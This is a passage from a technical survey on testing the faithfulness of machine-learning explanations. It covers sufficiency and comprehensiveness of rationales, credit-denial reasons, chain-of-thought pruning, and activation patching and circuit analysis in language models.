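| Rationale A | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Rationale B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Rationale A scores better on sufficiency and rationale B scores better on comprehensiveness because the review praises the film twice. Rationale A contains one complete piece of praise, which is enough by itself for a positive classification, but deleting it leaves the other piece. Rationale B contains one word from each piece. The two words are weak evidence out of context, but deleting them damages both pieces, and the model then classifies the review as negative.

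As with applicant A's guarantor, a low necessity score doesn't show that the model ignored the cited words.

### When human rationales score badly

Human rationales, the parts of an input that people mark as evidence for an answer, do not always do well on both scores. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested them on six data sets with four kinds of model. They subtracted the sufficiency score from 1, so that higher is better for both measures. Their most accurate classifier was RoBERTa, a language model that they trained on each task. With RoBERTa, the comprehensiveness of human rationales averaged only about 0.3 to 0.5, and their sufficiency was lower than with simpler and less accurate models on five of the six data sets.

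Some low scores come from gaps in the annotation. In one hostile Wikipedia comment, the annotator missed a second personal attack. The marked words had a sufficiency of 1.0 but a comprehensiveness of 0.001, because the unmarked attack was enough for the same prediction. Another task was to check the release date of the album *No Way Out*. The annotator marked the sentence with the date but not the one with the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005.

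Other low scores come from the model. In one example, a man "sits" on a couch in the first text and is "laying" down in the second. A person needs only those two words to see the contradiction, but the model didn't detect it from them alone, so sufficiency was 0.002. Human rationales mark what people consider evidence for the correct answer, but a model may have learned to use something else, in which case a human rationale should score badly as an account of the model.

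The model's default prediction can also distort the scores. Annotators looking for personal attacks mark nothing in a harmless comment, which leaves the rationale empty. The model predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, so one such rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971.

Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each score with the model's output for an empty text, m(∅). Apart from limiting the results to between 0 and 1, their formulas amount to

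normalized sufficiency = [m(r) − m(∅)] / [m(x) − m(∅)]

normalized comprehensiveness = [m(x) − m(x without r)] / [m(x) − m(∅)].

If the film-review model gives an empty text 0.50, rationale B has a normalized sufficiency of 0.20/0.45, or 0.44. If the model gives an empty text 0.80, the normalized sufficiency is 0, because the model is less confident with rationale B than with no words. On the Wikipedia comments, normalization showed that rationales for "no attack" were barely more informative than an empty text.

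They also tested rationales for redundancy by deleting random words from them and plotting how the scores fell. The rationale contains more than the model needs if sufficiency stays high as words disappear, whereas a quick fall suggests that the model needs the words in combination. Rationales for classifying a single text, such as a film review, contained more redundancy than those for comparing a document with a question or claim.

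The opposite mismatch occurs with images, where an explanation can score well even though people can't make sense of it. Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024), in *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, built a method called SHAPE that covers random parts of an image 6,000 times and rates each pixel by how much the model's output changes when that pixel is hidden. Most of the resulting maps look like scattered blotches. They then deleted pixels in order of importance, or added them in that order, and measured the area under the curve of the model's score:

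| Method (ResNet101 image classifier) | Adding pixels (higher is better) | Deleting pixels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.687 | 0.174 |
| RISE | 0.788 | 0.150 |
| SHAPE | 0.844 | 0.088 |

SHAPE also beat GradCAM, a popular method whose maps usually highlight the object itself, on the two other networks in the experiment. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the tests are unreliable and that evaluation needs human judgment. But people can judge only whether a map makes sense to them. The network may depend on those scattered pixels, which would make the map faithful but useless to most readers. The tests and SHAPE may also share a flaw, since both rely on how the network's output changes when large parts of an image are missing.

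### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting most of a text produces fragments that the model never saw in training. The usual objection is that nobody can tell whether the score fell because the model lost evidence or because the input was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection is too weak. They argue that the cause of the fall is clear for a given trained model, since only the input changed.

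Hase and colleagues' own objection is that explanations relying on unfamiliar inputs are "socially misaligned", meaning that they convey something different from what people expect. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on accidents such as its random initial weights. Suppose someone trains a classifier on single words and then explains its predictions by replacing the word with a special "mask" token. Every explanation compares the prediction with the model's output for the mask token, which the model never learned to handle because the training data contained no mask tokens.

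To compare ways of removing words, they trained BERT and RoBERTa ten times each on two tasks, using different random seeds. They then chose 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, removed them with each of five methods, and measured accuracy. Every method removed the same words, so they attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar the altered inputs were.

The two best methods were replacing words with the mask token and blocking the model's attention to them. Setting a word's internal vector to zero was up to 10.5 percentage points worse than using the mask token. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model and averaging the predictions was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. New words can also change the correct answer, so this last result doesn't prove that the filled-in texts were less natural.

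Their main remedy is to also train the model on a copy of each training text that has the same label but keeps only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. This made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words but lowered their accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points. After this training, the choice of removal method hardly mattered.

The explanation scores also got worse. For each text, Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words and kept the best. On a yes-or-no question-answering task, these sets averaged 55.8 points for comprehensiveness with ordinary models, but only 31.6 with models that had seen fragments in training. On another task, the sufficiency score, where lower is better, rose from −1.5 to 15.4. Words that pushed the model's confidence up or down had been easier to find when the fragments were unfamiliar.

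This remedy helps a developer who can train the model this way before using it, but an auditor who retrains a bank's finished model would be explaining a different model.

Other remedies leave the model unchanged. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, erase words only partly. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they set a random share of these to zero. For words the explanation rates as important, they keep more of the numbers when testing sufficiency and zero more of them when testing comprehensiveness. This also lets the scores distinguish two explanations that choose the same words but give them different weights.

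Zhao and Aletras measured how often each score rated an explanation from an attribution method above a random one. Partial erasure raised this share from 39.4% to 52.9% for comprehensiveness and from 34.9% to 46.2% for sufficiency. The improvement is large, but random guessing would achieve 50%. The test also assumes that the attribution methods are more faithful than random rankings, which is part of what the scores are meant to measure.

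Comparing with random rankings is more informative when the texts themselves come from a new source. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained classifiers on one kind of review and tested them on others. They expected explanations to become less faithful, but the scores often rose. These are the normalized comprehensiveness scores for a model trained on Yelp reviews:

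| Test reviews | DeepLift, an attribution method | Random ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| IMDB | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The explanations score higher on unfamiliar reviews only because the model becomes more sensitive to losing words of any kind. Random rankings improve by the same amount, so Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend judging a method by how far its score exceeds that of a random ranking.

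### Two scores, two faults in hate-speech classifiers

Sufficiency and necessity scores can also help find faults in a model. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "I hate women". In a good hate-speech classifier, "women" should have high necessity here, since "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. It should have low sufficiency, since merely mentioning women isn't hateful.

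"Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers: A Case Study in Hate Speech Detection" estimates a word's necessity by replacing it, sometimes along with other words, and measuring how often the classifier's prediction changes. It estimates the word's sufficiency by keeping it, replacing other words, and measuring how often the prediction stays the same. A language model writes the replacements, which makes the altered sentences more natural than deletion would. The model was trained only on harmless text because it might otherwise write something hateful around a word like "women". The classifier would then correctly flag the sentence, but the explanation would wrongly attribute the prediction to "women".

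They trained six classifiers on three data sets, with labels for either hate speech or abuse in general, and scored the words "women" and "Muslims" in openly hateful sentences. The table compares two classifiers trained on abuse labels from different data sets, named after the data sets' first authors:

| Result for "Muslims" | Founta classifier | Davidson classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP value | 0.39 | 0.37 |
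| Necessity | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Sufficiency | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Neutral or positive sentences about Muslims wrongly flagged | 78% | 22% |

SHAP gives the word nearly the same importance in both classifiers. The sufficiency scores show that the first one reacts much more to the word itself, which is consistent with its far higher error rate on harmless sentences such as "I live with two Muslims". The word "women" had a sufficiency of only 0.34 in the Founta classifier, which wrongly flagged 2% of harmless sentences mentioning women.

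Low necessity scores suggest a different fault, which is that the classifier flags hostile language whatever its target. Of the six classifiers, the Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity scores for both words. It flagged 37% of hostile sentences about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". A classifier trained on hate labels from a third data set had necessity scores of 0.96 and 0.97 and flagged none of these sentences.

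Balkır and colleagues also count it as an error when a classifier flags abuse of individuals or of groups such as artists. That is fair for classifiers meant to detect hate speech, but the abuse labels don't require a protected target, so a classifier trained on them may be right to flag such abuse.

### Three scores, three winners

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that common scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Along with sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the paper considers infidelity, which treats an attribution as a prediction of how much the model's output will change when an input changes. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions, so lower is better.

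Their proof uses a model with four yes-or-no features. With all four present, the output is 20. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. If only two features remain, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. They compare three attributions and use the two highest-rated features of each as its rationale:

| Attribution to features 1–4 | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
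|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution does better than the other on one score. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing each feature on its own, but features 1 and 2 produce almost no output without the other two. The example shows that such reversals can happen even when adding a feature never lowers the model's output, but it doesn't show how often they happen with real models.

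According to Shanklin and colleagues, anyone who designs a faithfulness score has to make three choices:

- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs to test.
- **Assessment:** what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine the results into one number.

They describe eight published scores in these terms. Two test whether attributions match changes in the output, three test whether changing the cited features changes the output, and three test whether the cited features support the output or make the other features irrelevant.

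They think the scores disagree because the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete. A faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but a list of words doesn't specify a claim. Rationale A is accurate, as far as the deletion test can show, if it means "these words were enough for a positive rating", but not if it means "the rating depended on these words". Evaluators should therefore ask what claim the explanation makes in the setting where people use it, instead of looking for one correct score.

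### Notices of credit denial

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the reasons U.S. lenders must give applicants when they deny credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to give the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness. The notice doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the rules don't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons.

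In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons given in a credit denial notice. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant's score with that of an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

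The result depends on the reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues argue for one close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the lender denied the application rather than approving it. One example in the official interpretation also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but the researchers illustrate it with a stronger applicant, who has a favourable 75th-percentile value on every feature. Comparison with such a strong applicant could make a factor look like a principal reason for denial even if the denied applicant's value would have been good enough for approval.

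Deciding how to treat interactions is harder. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, the combination of a short credit history and high use of available credit adds 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds points alone. Late payments add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
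| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the applicant's score is 3.5 points above the limit for approval, correcting either of these factors alone would still lead to a denial, but correcting either of the omitted ones would lead to approval, so the notice would leave out both but-for causes. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

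Ranking factors by their individual effects doesn't solve the problem in general, because it gives no credit to redundant causes, such as two bad factors that would each trigger the same penalty. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a replacement rule, but they conclude that a lender using Shapley shares must justify letting these determine which reasons an applicant sees, since one purpose of the notice is to help applicants correct errors and improve their applications.

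### Are written reasoning steps necessary or sufficient?

Many language models write a series of reasoning steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. Readers may take these steps as an explanation of the answer, so researchers have begun to test them for necessity and sufficiency.

In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapt Pearl's probabilities of sufficiency and necessity. They count a reasoning chain as sufficient if it leads to the correct answer. To test whether a step is necessary, they replace it with a different one, have a model rewrite the rest of the chain several times, and have another model judge the results. The more often the new chains fail, the more necessary the original step was. They drop steps whose necessity falls below a threshold.

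On simple school mathematics problems, pruning shortened the average reasoning chain from 8.1 steps to 2.0 and raised accuracy from 90% to 97%. On problems from a difficult mathematics competition, the average fell only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. The algorithm has access to the correct answer while it prunes, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that a model would do better on new problems by writing less. However, Yu and colleagues also used the pruned chains as examples and training data for models, which then reasoned more briefly without losing accuracy.

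Because the model can continue after a step is replaced, the step counts as necessary only if the model can't reach the answer another way. Suppose the problem is 99² + 99 + 1 and the step "99² = 9801" is replaced. The model can calculate the square again, so the step looks unnecessary, even though the original answer may have relied on it.

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) instead delete reasoning steps and make the model answer immediately. They call a set of steps sufficient if the model then answers correctly in at least four of five attempts. The single step "The answer is 9901" would pass this test, so they remove steps that give away the answer. They also require the remaining steps to be "attainable", meaning that the model would be reasonably likely to write them in response to the problem.

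They studied five models on two sets of mathematics problems, and included only problems that a model solved with its reasoning but usually failed without it, so the chain as a whole was necessary for a reliable answer. They cut off each chain at the point where the model could already answer, then removed further steps one at a time as long as the rest remained sufficient and attainable.

The order of removal came from one of three sources. One used gradients to estimate how much each step influenced later ones, another asked a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge the steps by reading them, and the third was random. These are the ranges of average results across the models and problem sets:

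| Source of the order | Share of steps that remained |
|---|---|
| Influence inside the model | 18–31% |
| Random | 22–33% |
| Gemini's judgment | 31–43% |

Most of the steps before the answer could therefore be removed. Ordering the steps by the model's internal influence gave the smallest sets in nine of ten comparisons, though often by only a few percentage points. Ordering them by Gemini's judgment did worse than a random order every time, so a step that looks important to a reader may not be necessary for the model's answer.

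Nikankin and colleagues describe the remaining steps as important because the answer fails without them. More precisely, each remaining step is needed once the others have been deleted. As with dropping features from a loan application, deleting steps in a different order could leave a different set. Cutting the chain off early reduces redundancy among the steps but can't rule it out.

They also trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether a step was removable. These were right at least 80% of the time, compared with at most 60% for Gemini reading the same text. The classifiers used only activity from that step and earlier ones, so the model's internal state carried information about a step's importance before the model wrote the steps that depended on it.

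## Testing components inside a neural network

If a classifier can predict a reasoning step's importance from a model's internal activity, that activity contains information about the step's importance, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers change the activity and check whether the output changes. Such experiments provide most of the causal evidence in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal parts.

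A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. A circuit is a subset of these components hypothesised to carry out a particular behaviour.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call a circuit necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the circuit alone reproduces it. They score the two criteria as

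necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit removed) / (performance of the full model)

sufficiency = (performance with only the circuit) / (performance of the full model).

They add that a small circuit rarely meets both criteria, and that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

### Four experiments

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a good language model adds the name "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a very similar prompt with the opposite answer. Researchers call the run on the original prompt "clean" and the run on the altered prompt "corrupted". They can test a component's role in the original answer in four ways:

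| Experiment | Positive result | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the component from the clean run | The right answer disappears | The model needed the component, given how the other components responded |
| Keep only the component and replace all other activity | The right answer remains | The component can produce the answer without help from the others |
| Patch its clean activity into the corrupted run | The right answer returns | Its activity is enough to restore the answer while the rest of the network keeps running |
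| Patch its corrupted activity into the clean run | The right answer disappears | The answer depended on how its activity differs between the two prompts |

The results of the first two experiments depend on what replaces the activity researchers remove. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes three common choices: zeros, the component's average activity over a data set, and its activity on another input. It cites an argument for the third choice, that zeros and averages can put the network into states no real input would produce. Deleting words from a text raises the same problem.

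Some researchers edit a network's activity through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The approximation is never exact, so when researchers change a feature and put the result back into the model, part of the effect comes from the approximation error. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that adding the error back isolates the effect of the edit, although the edited activity may still be unlike anything that occurs naturally.

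Keeping only one component and replacing the activity of all the others is a stricter test than patching that component's clean activity into a corrupted run. After a patch, later components can still respond to the new activity. They can't respond when researchers hold them at replacement values, so a component can pass the patching test and fail the stricter one. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model of protein sequences, uses the stricter test. It sets every component outside a proposed circuit to zero and checks whether the circuit still produces the behaviour.

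Neither patching experiment can detect components that respond only to what the two prompts have in common. Suppose one head detects that the sentence mentions two people. Its activity is the same in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing, even if the model couldn't answer without that head. The corrupted prompt acts as a foil, and patching finds only components whose activity differs between the original prompt and that foil.

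Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, link sufficiency to patching clean activity into a corrupted run, and necessity to the reverse. The documentation for *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses the same labels. It recommends the sufficiency test to users who want to know "which components alone flip the call". The word "alone" is misleading because the rest of the network is still running.

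### Why the two patching directions disagree

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the difference with two tiny networks. In each one, two components, here called P and Q, feed an output unit. In the AND network the output is on only if both P and Q are on, and in the OR network it is on if at least one of them is. Both are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. Patching P then has these effects:

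| Patch | AND network | OR network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean P into the corrupted run (P on, Q off) | Output stays off | Output comes on |
| Corrupted P into the clean run (P off, Q on) | Output goes off | Output stays on |

The results for Q are the same. Patching clean activity into the corrupted run therefore finds both paths in the OR network and neither in the AND network, while patching in the other direction does the opposite.

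Patching in both directions doesn't always solve the problem. The loan model contains both kinds of gate: an AND combines income and debt, and an OR combines that result with the guarantor. Suppose the clean run is applicant A, who has all three features, and the corrupted run is an applicant who has none. Patching one feature at a time into the corrupted run finds only the guarantor, and patching one at a time into the clean run finds nothing. Finding the role of income or debt requires patching two features at once.

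The OR network also shows that more than one circuit can score perfectly on both of Barez and colleagues' measures. The circuit made up of P and the output unit has a sufficiency of 1, because the output stays on when we switch off Q. It also has a necessity of 1, because the output goes off when we switch off P and the output unit. The circuit made up of Q and the output unit also scores 1 on both measures. The necessity scores are high because both circuits include the output unit.

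### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model, found in GPT-2 small. The circuit performs indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Its 26 attention heads include Name Mover heads, which copy a name to the output, and S-Inhibition heads, which steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name.

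Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. These scores are logarithmic. The full model's average difference of 3.56 corresponds to making the right name about 35 times as probable as the other. They tested the circuit in three ways:

- **Faithfulness:** The circuit should perform about as well as the full model when they remove everything else. The two logit differences were 0.46 apart, or 13% of the full model's.
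- **Completeness:** If they remove the same components from the circuit and from the full model, the two should still perform alike, whichever components they choose.
- **Minimality:** For each component in the circuit, there should be some set of other components whose prior removal makes removing this one matter.

The OR network shows why faithfulness isn't enough. The circuit consisting of P and the output unit is faithful but not complete, because removing P turns the output off in the circuit but not in the full network, where Q keeps it on. Adding Q makes the circuit complete. The larger circuit also passes the minimality test, because removing P makes a difference once Q is gone, even though it makes none while Q is present. This kind of minimality allows redundant components, unlike the minimality of a sufficient reason.

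When Wang and colleagues removed the main Name Movers, other heads, which they named Backup Name Movers, began copying the name instead. A simple removal test therefore understated how much the Name Movers contribute in a normal run, which is why Wang and colleagues needed the stricter tests.

Backup heads take over the copying only after the main heads have stopped, much as Billy's rock hits the bottle only if Suzy's doesn't. The second path in the OR network, by contrast, is on all along. Researchers can measure what the Name Movers normally do by removing them while holding the backup heads at their normal activity. They should let the backup heads respond if they want to predict how the damaged model will behave. Both are reasonable tests of necessity, but they can give different results for the same head. Wang and colleagues concluded that their three tests supported the circuit but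 also revealed gaps in their explanation.

### When a sufficient component becomes "the mechanism"

Two position papers from 2026 argue that researchers often claim more than such experiments show. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in which researchers patch a set of components, see the behaviour change, and call the set "the mechanism". The experiment shows that the patch is enough to shift the model's output on average, but not that the behaviour would fail without those components or that no other components could produce it.

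Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supports, though this result depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes". They attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings, and endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch in both directions.

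They also argue that a claim of necessity is a counterfactual about a particular input, so patching results averaged over many inputs can't establish it. This is less of an obstacle in a neural network than in medicine, where nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Researchers can rerun the same prompt with a component removed, but they still have to decide what to hold fixed, as the backup heads show.

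Lin and Liu (2026) object in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that papers rarely state the assumptions behind their causal conclusions. For activation patching, they list three: the components tested account for every route to the behaviour, the patch doesn't activate a parallel route, and the chosen metric captures the behaviour of interest. They checked several sets of papers for a section stating such assumptions. They also counted papers that treated a test score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions separately.

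| Sample | Papers with a section on assumptions | Papers treating a score as causal support |
|---|---|---|
| 10 papers, including a search of the main text | 0 | 5, and 3 more in part |
| 30 papers, abstracts and publication details only | 0 | 19 or 26, depending on the rule for disagreements |
| 20 of those 30, coded again from abstracts | 0 | 16 |

The counts for the larger samples are weak evidence, because an abstract can't show whether the main text has a section on assumptions. That finding depends mainly on the ten papers, which Lin and Liu chose deliberately and only one person coded. Some papers also test an assumption without listing it. For example, Wang and colleagues' completeness test checks whether their circuit leaves out other routes.

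Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and how they support it. They also want authors to list their assumptions in the paper, with the evidence that would count against each one and how the conclusions would change if it failed. An earlier case illustrates their concern about parallel routes.

### Patches that act through a dormant route

Researchers often patch only one direction in a component's activity (a weighted combination of its neurons) to try to isolate a single concept. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can produce the expected effect through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

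A network with three hidden units illustrates the problem. For an input x, the units have the values h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The network simply copies x to the output through h₃. The unit h₁ has no connection to the output, while h₂ has one but is always zero. The table shows what happens when we patch activity from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

| State | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
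|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run with x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run with x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Patch h₁ and h₂ completely | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Between the two runs, h₁ differs by 4 and h₂ stays the same. The directional patch divides that difference between h₁ and h₂, which switches on h₂ and changes the output to 5. This patch has the same effect as patching h₃, even though neither h₁ nor h₂ contributes to the output in a normal run.

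Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the disconnected part of the direction and patching again. In this example, that leaves only h₂, which is zero in both runs, so the new patch has no effect, showing that the original effect was an illusion. Another check is to patch the whole component, as in the last row. On the indirect-object task, Makelov and colleagues found an MLP direction whose patch reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching the whole MLP increased it slightly, by 8%.

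Checking whether the patched activity is unusually large wouldn't reveal the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* explains that a patch along one direction never moves activity further than the full difference between the two runs. In the example, the patch moves activity by about 2.8, and the two runs are about 5.7 apart.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. How much the illusion matters depends on the purpose of the patch. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that an edit can be useful for controlling a model even if it doesn't reveal how the model normally works. A developer who only wants to change the output may not care which route the patch uses, but a researcher who reports that the model stores a concept along the patched direction would be wrong.

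### Patching one component at a time

Descriptions of circuits often combine effects that researchers measured separately. Patching a Name Mover head might change the logit difference by 0.5 on its own, but by a different amount after a head in an earlier layer has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, studied when separate patches can reveal such an interaction.

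Let a be the activity of an earlier component and b that of a later one, each summarized by one number. Normally b = ma + c, and a has the value a₀ in the clean run. If we patch the earlier component, the later one responds, so b = ma + c still holds. If we patch the later component, a stays at a₀. The expression

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is therefore zero in both experiments. Two theories of the output that differ only by a multiple of this expression make the same predictions for every separate patch, but they disagree about what happens when both components change.

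The problem grows with the number of components. With two components, a cubic polynomial has 10 coefficients, and patching each component separately can determine at most 7 independent combinations of them, which leaves 3 of the 10 dimensions (30%) undetermined. With five components, it leaves 40 of 56 (71.4%) undetermined.

These figures assume exactly linear connections. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, separate patches could always detect, at least partly, an interaction among the cubic theories tested. But in 171 of the runs, the interaction that the connection predicted was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when Kadu and colleagues patched both sites together instead of separately. This measures how well an experiment could detect an interaction, not whether the models contained one.

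To measure an interaction directly, they combine four results:

T = Y(both changed) − Y(only the earlier changed) − Y(only the later changed) + Y(neither changed),

where Y is the logit difference. "Only the earlier changed" means that the later component is held at its normal output. If the effects simply add up, T is zero. For the two paths in the OR network, switching both off gives T = 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, and in the AND network it gives 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. The joint patch thus reveals the redundancy that separate patches into the clean run miss.

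Kadu and colleagues applied this test to S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers in the indirect-object circuit. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size (root mean square over the tested states). The median of each run's largest deviation was 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts, with criteria registered in advance, also found small interactions in all eight sentence templates.

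These results support adding the two effects in this part of the circuit, but Kadu and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory. They set the Name Mover's output themselves, so they didn't test how S-Inhibition heads change what it copies. They also couldn't determine whether the interaction was larger than for heads with no known role in the task, because most of those heads' interactions were too close to numerical noise.

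They also tried to predict the missing results from separate patches by fitting a cubic polynomial. The polynomial's median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for assuming no interaction. A researcher who needs to know whether two effects add up should therefore run the joint experiment.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

Most tests of a circuit use a limited sample of inputs and one or two ways of replacing the components outside it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead proves that a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full model's. One guarantee covers every input within a small radius of given examples, with the components outside the circuit held at fixed values. Another covers every combination of values that those components could take over a range of inputs.

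To prove such a guarantee, they place a copy of the circuit next to the full network and use a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. They tested the method on small image classifiers, and compared it with a search that checked only sampled inputs:

| Data set | Sampled circuits that held throughout the radius | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Average time for proved circuits |
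|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

The sampled search took less than a second on average. The proved circuits were only slightly larger, so the main drawback of the guarantee is the extra computing time. Circuits that Hadad and colleagues found by replacing the other components with zeros or averages were similarly fragile. Only 33% to 63% of them, depending on the data set and replacement, stayed accurate over the full range of replacement values.

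Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal". Their example is a network with two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

- v₁ computes x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ each compute x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ each compute x₁ ⊕ x₂.
- v₆ always gives 0.

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six components with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so the output is x₂. Several circuits compute the same output:

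| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | {v₁} |

The second example shows the limits of testing components one at a time. Because v₂ and v₃ cancel each other out, removing only one of them breaks the circuit, so each looks necessary. But removing both leaves v₁, which works by itself.

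This can't happen with the strict sufficient reasons of the loan model, because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. But adding a component to a working circuit can break it, as when v₂ joins v₁. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components never breaks a circuit under three conditions: a working circuit must satisfy both of their guarantees at once, the range of replacement values must cover the range of inputs, and any mixture of allowed activity must itself be allowed. When they hold, dropping components one at a time always ends in a subset-minimal circuit.

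Under the same conditions, working circuits and "blocking sets" have a duality like the one between sufficient and contrastive reasons. A blocking set is a set of components whose removal breaks every circuit. The smallest set that includes at least one component from every blocking set is a smallest working circuit. Searching for small blocking sets therefore gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest working circuit, and sometimes finds that circuit.

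A circuit proven to be minimal may not be unique. For example, the circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} both reproduce the network exactly, and neither contains anything redundant. The method also depends on verifiers that can't yet handle the largest models.

### An earlier dispute in neuroscience

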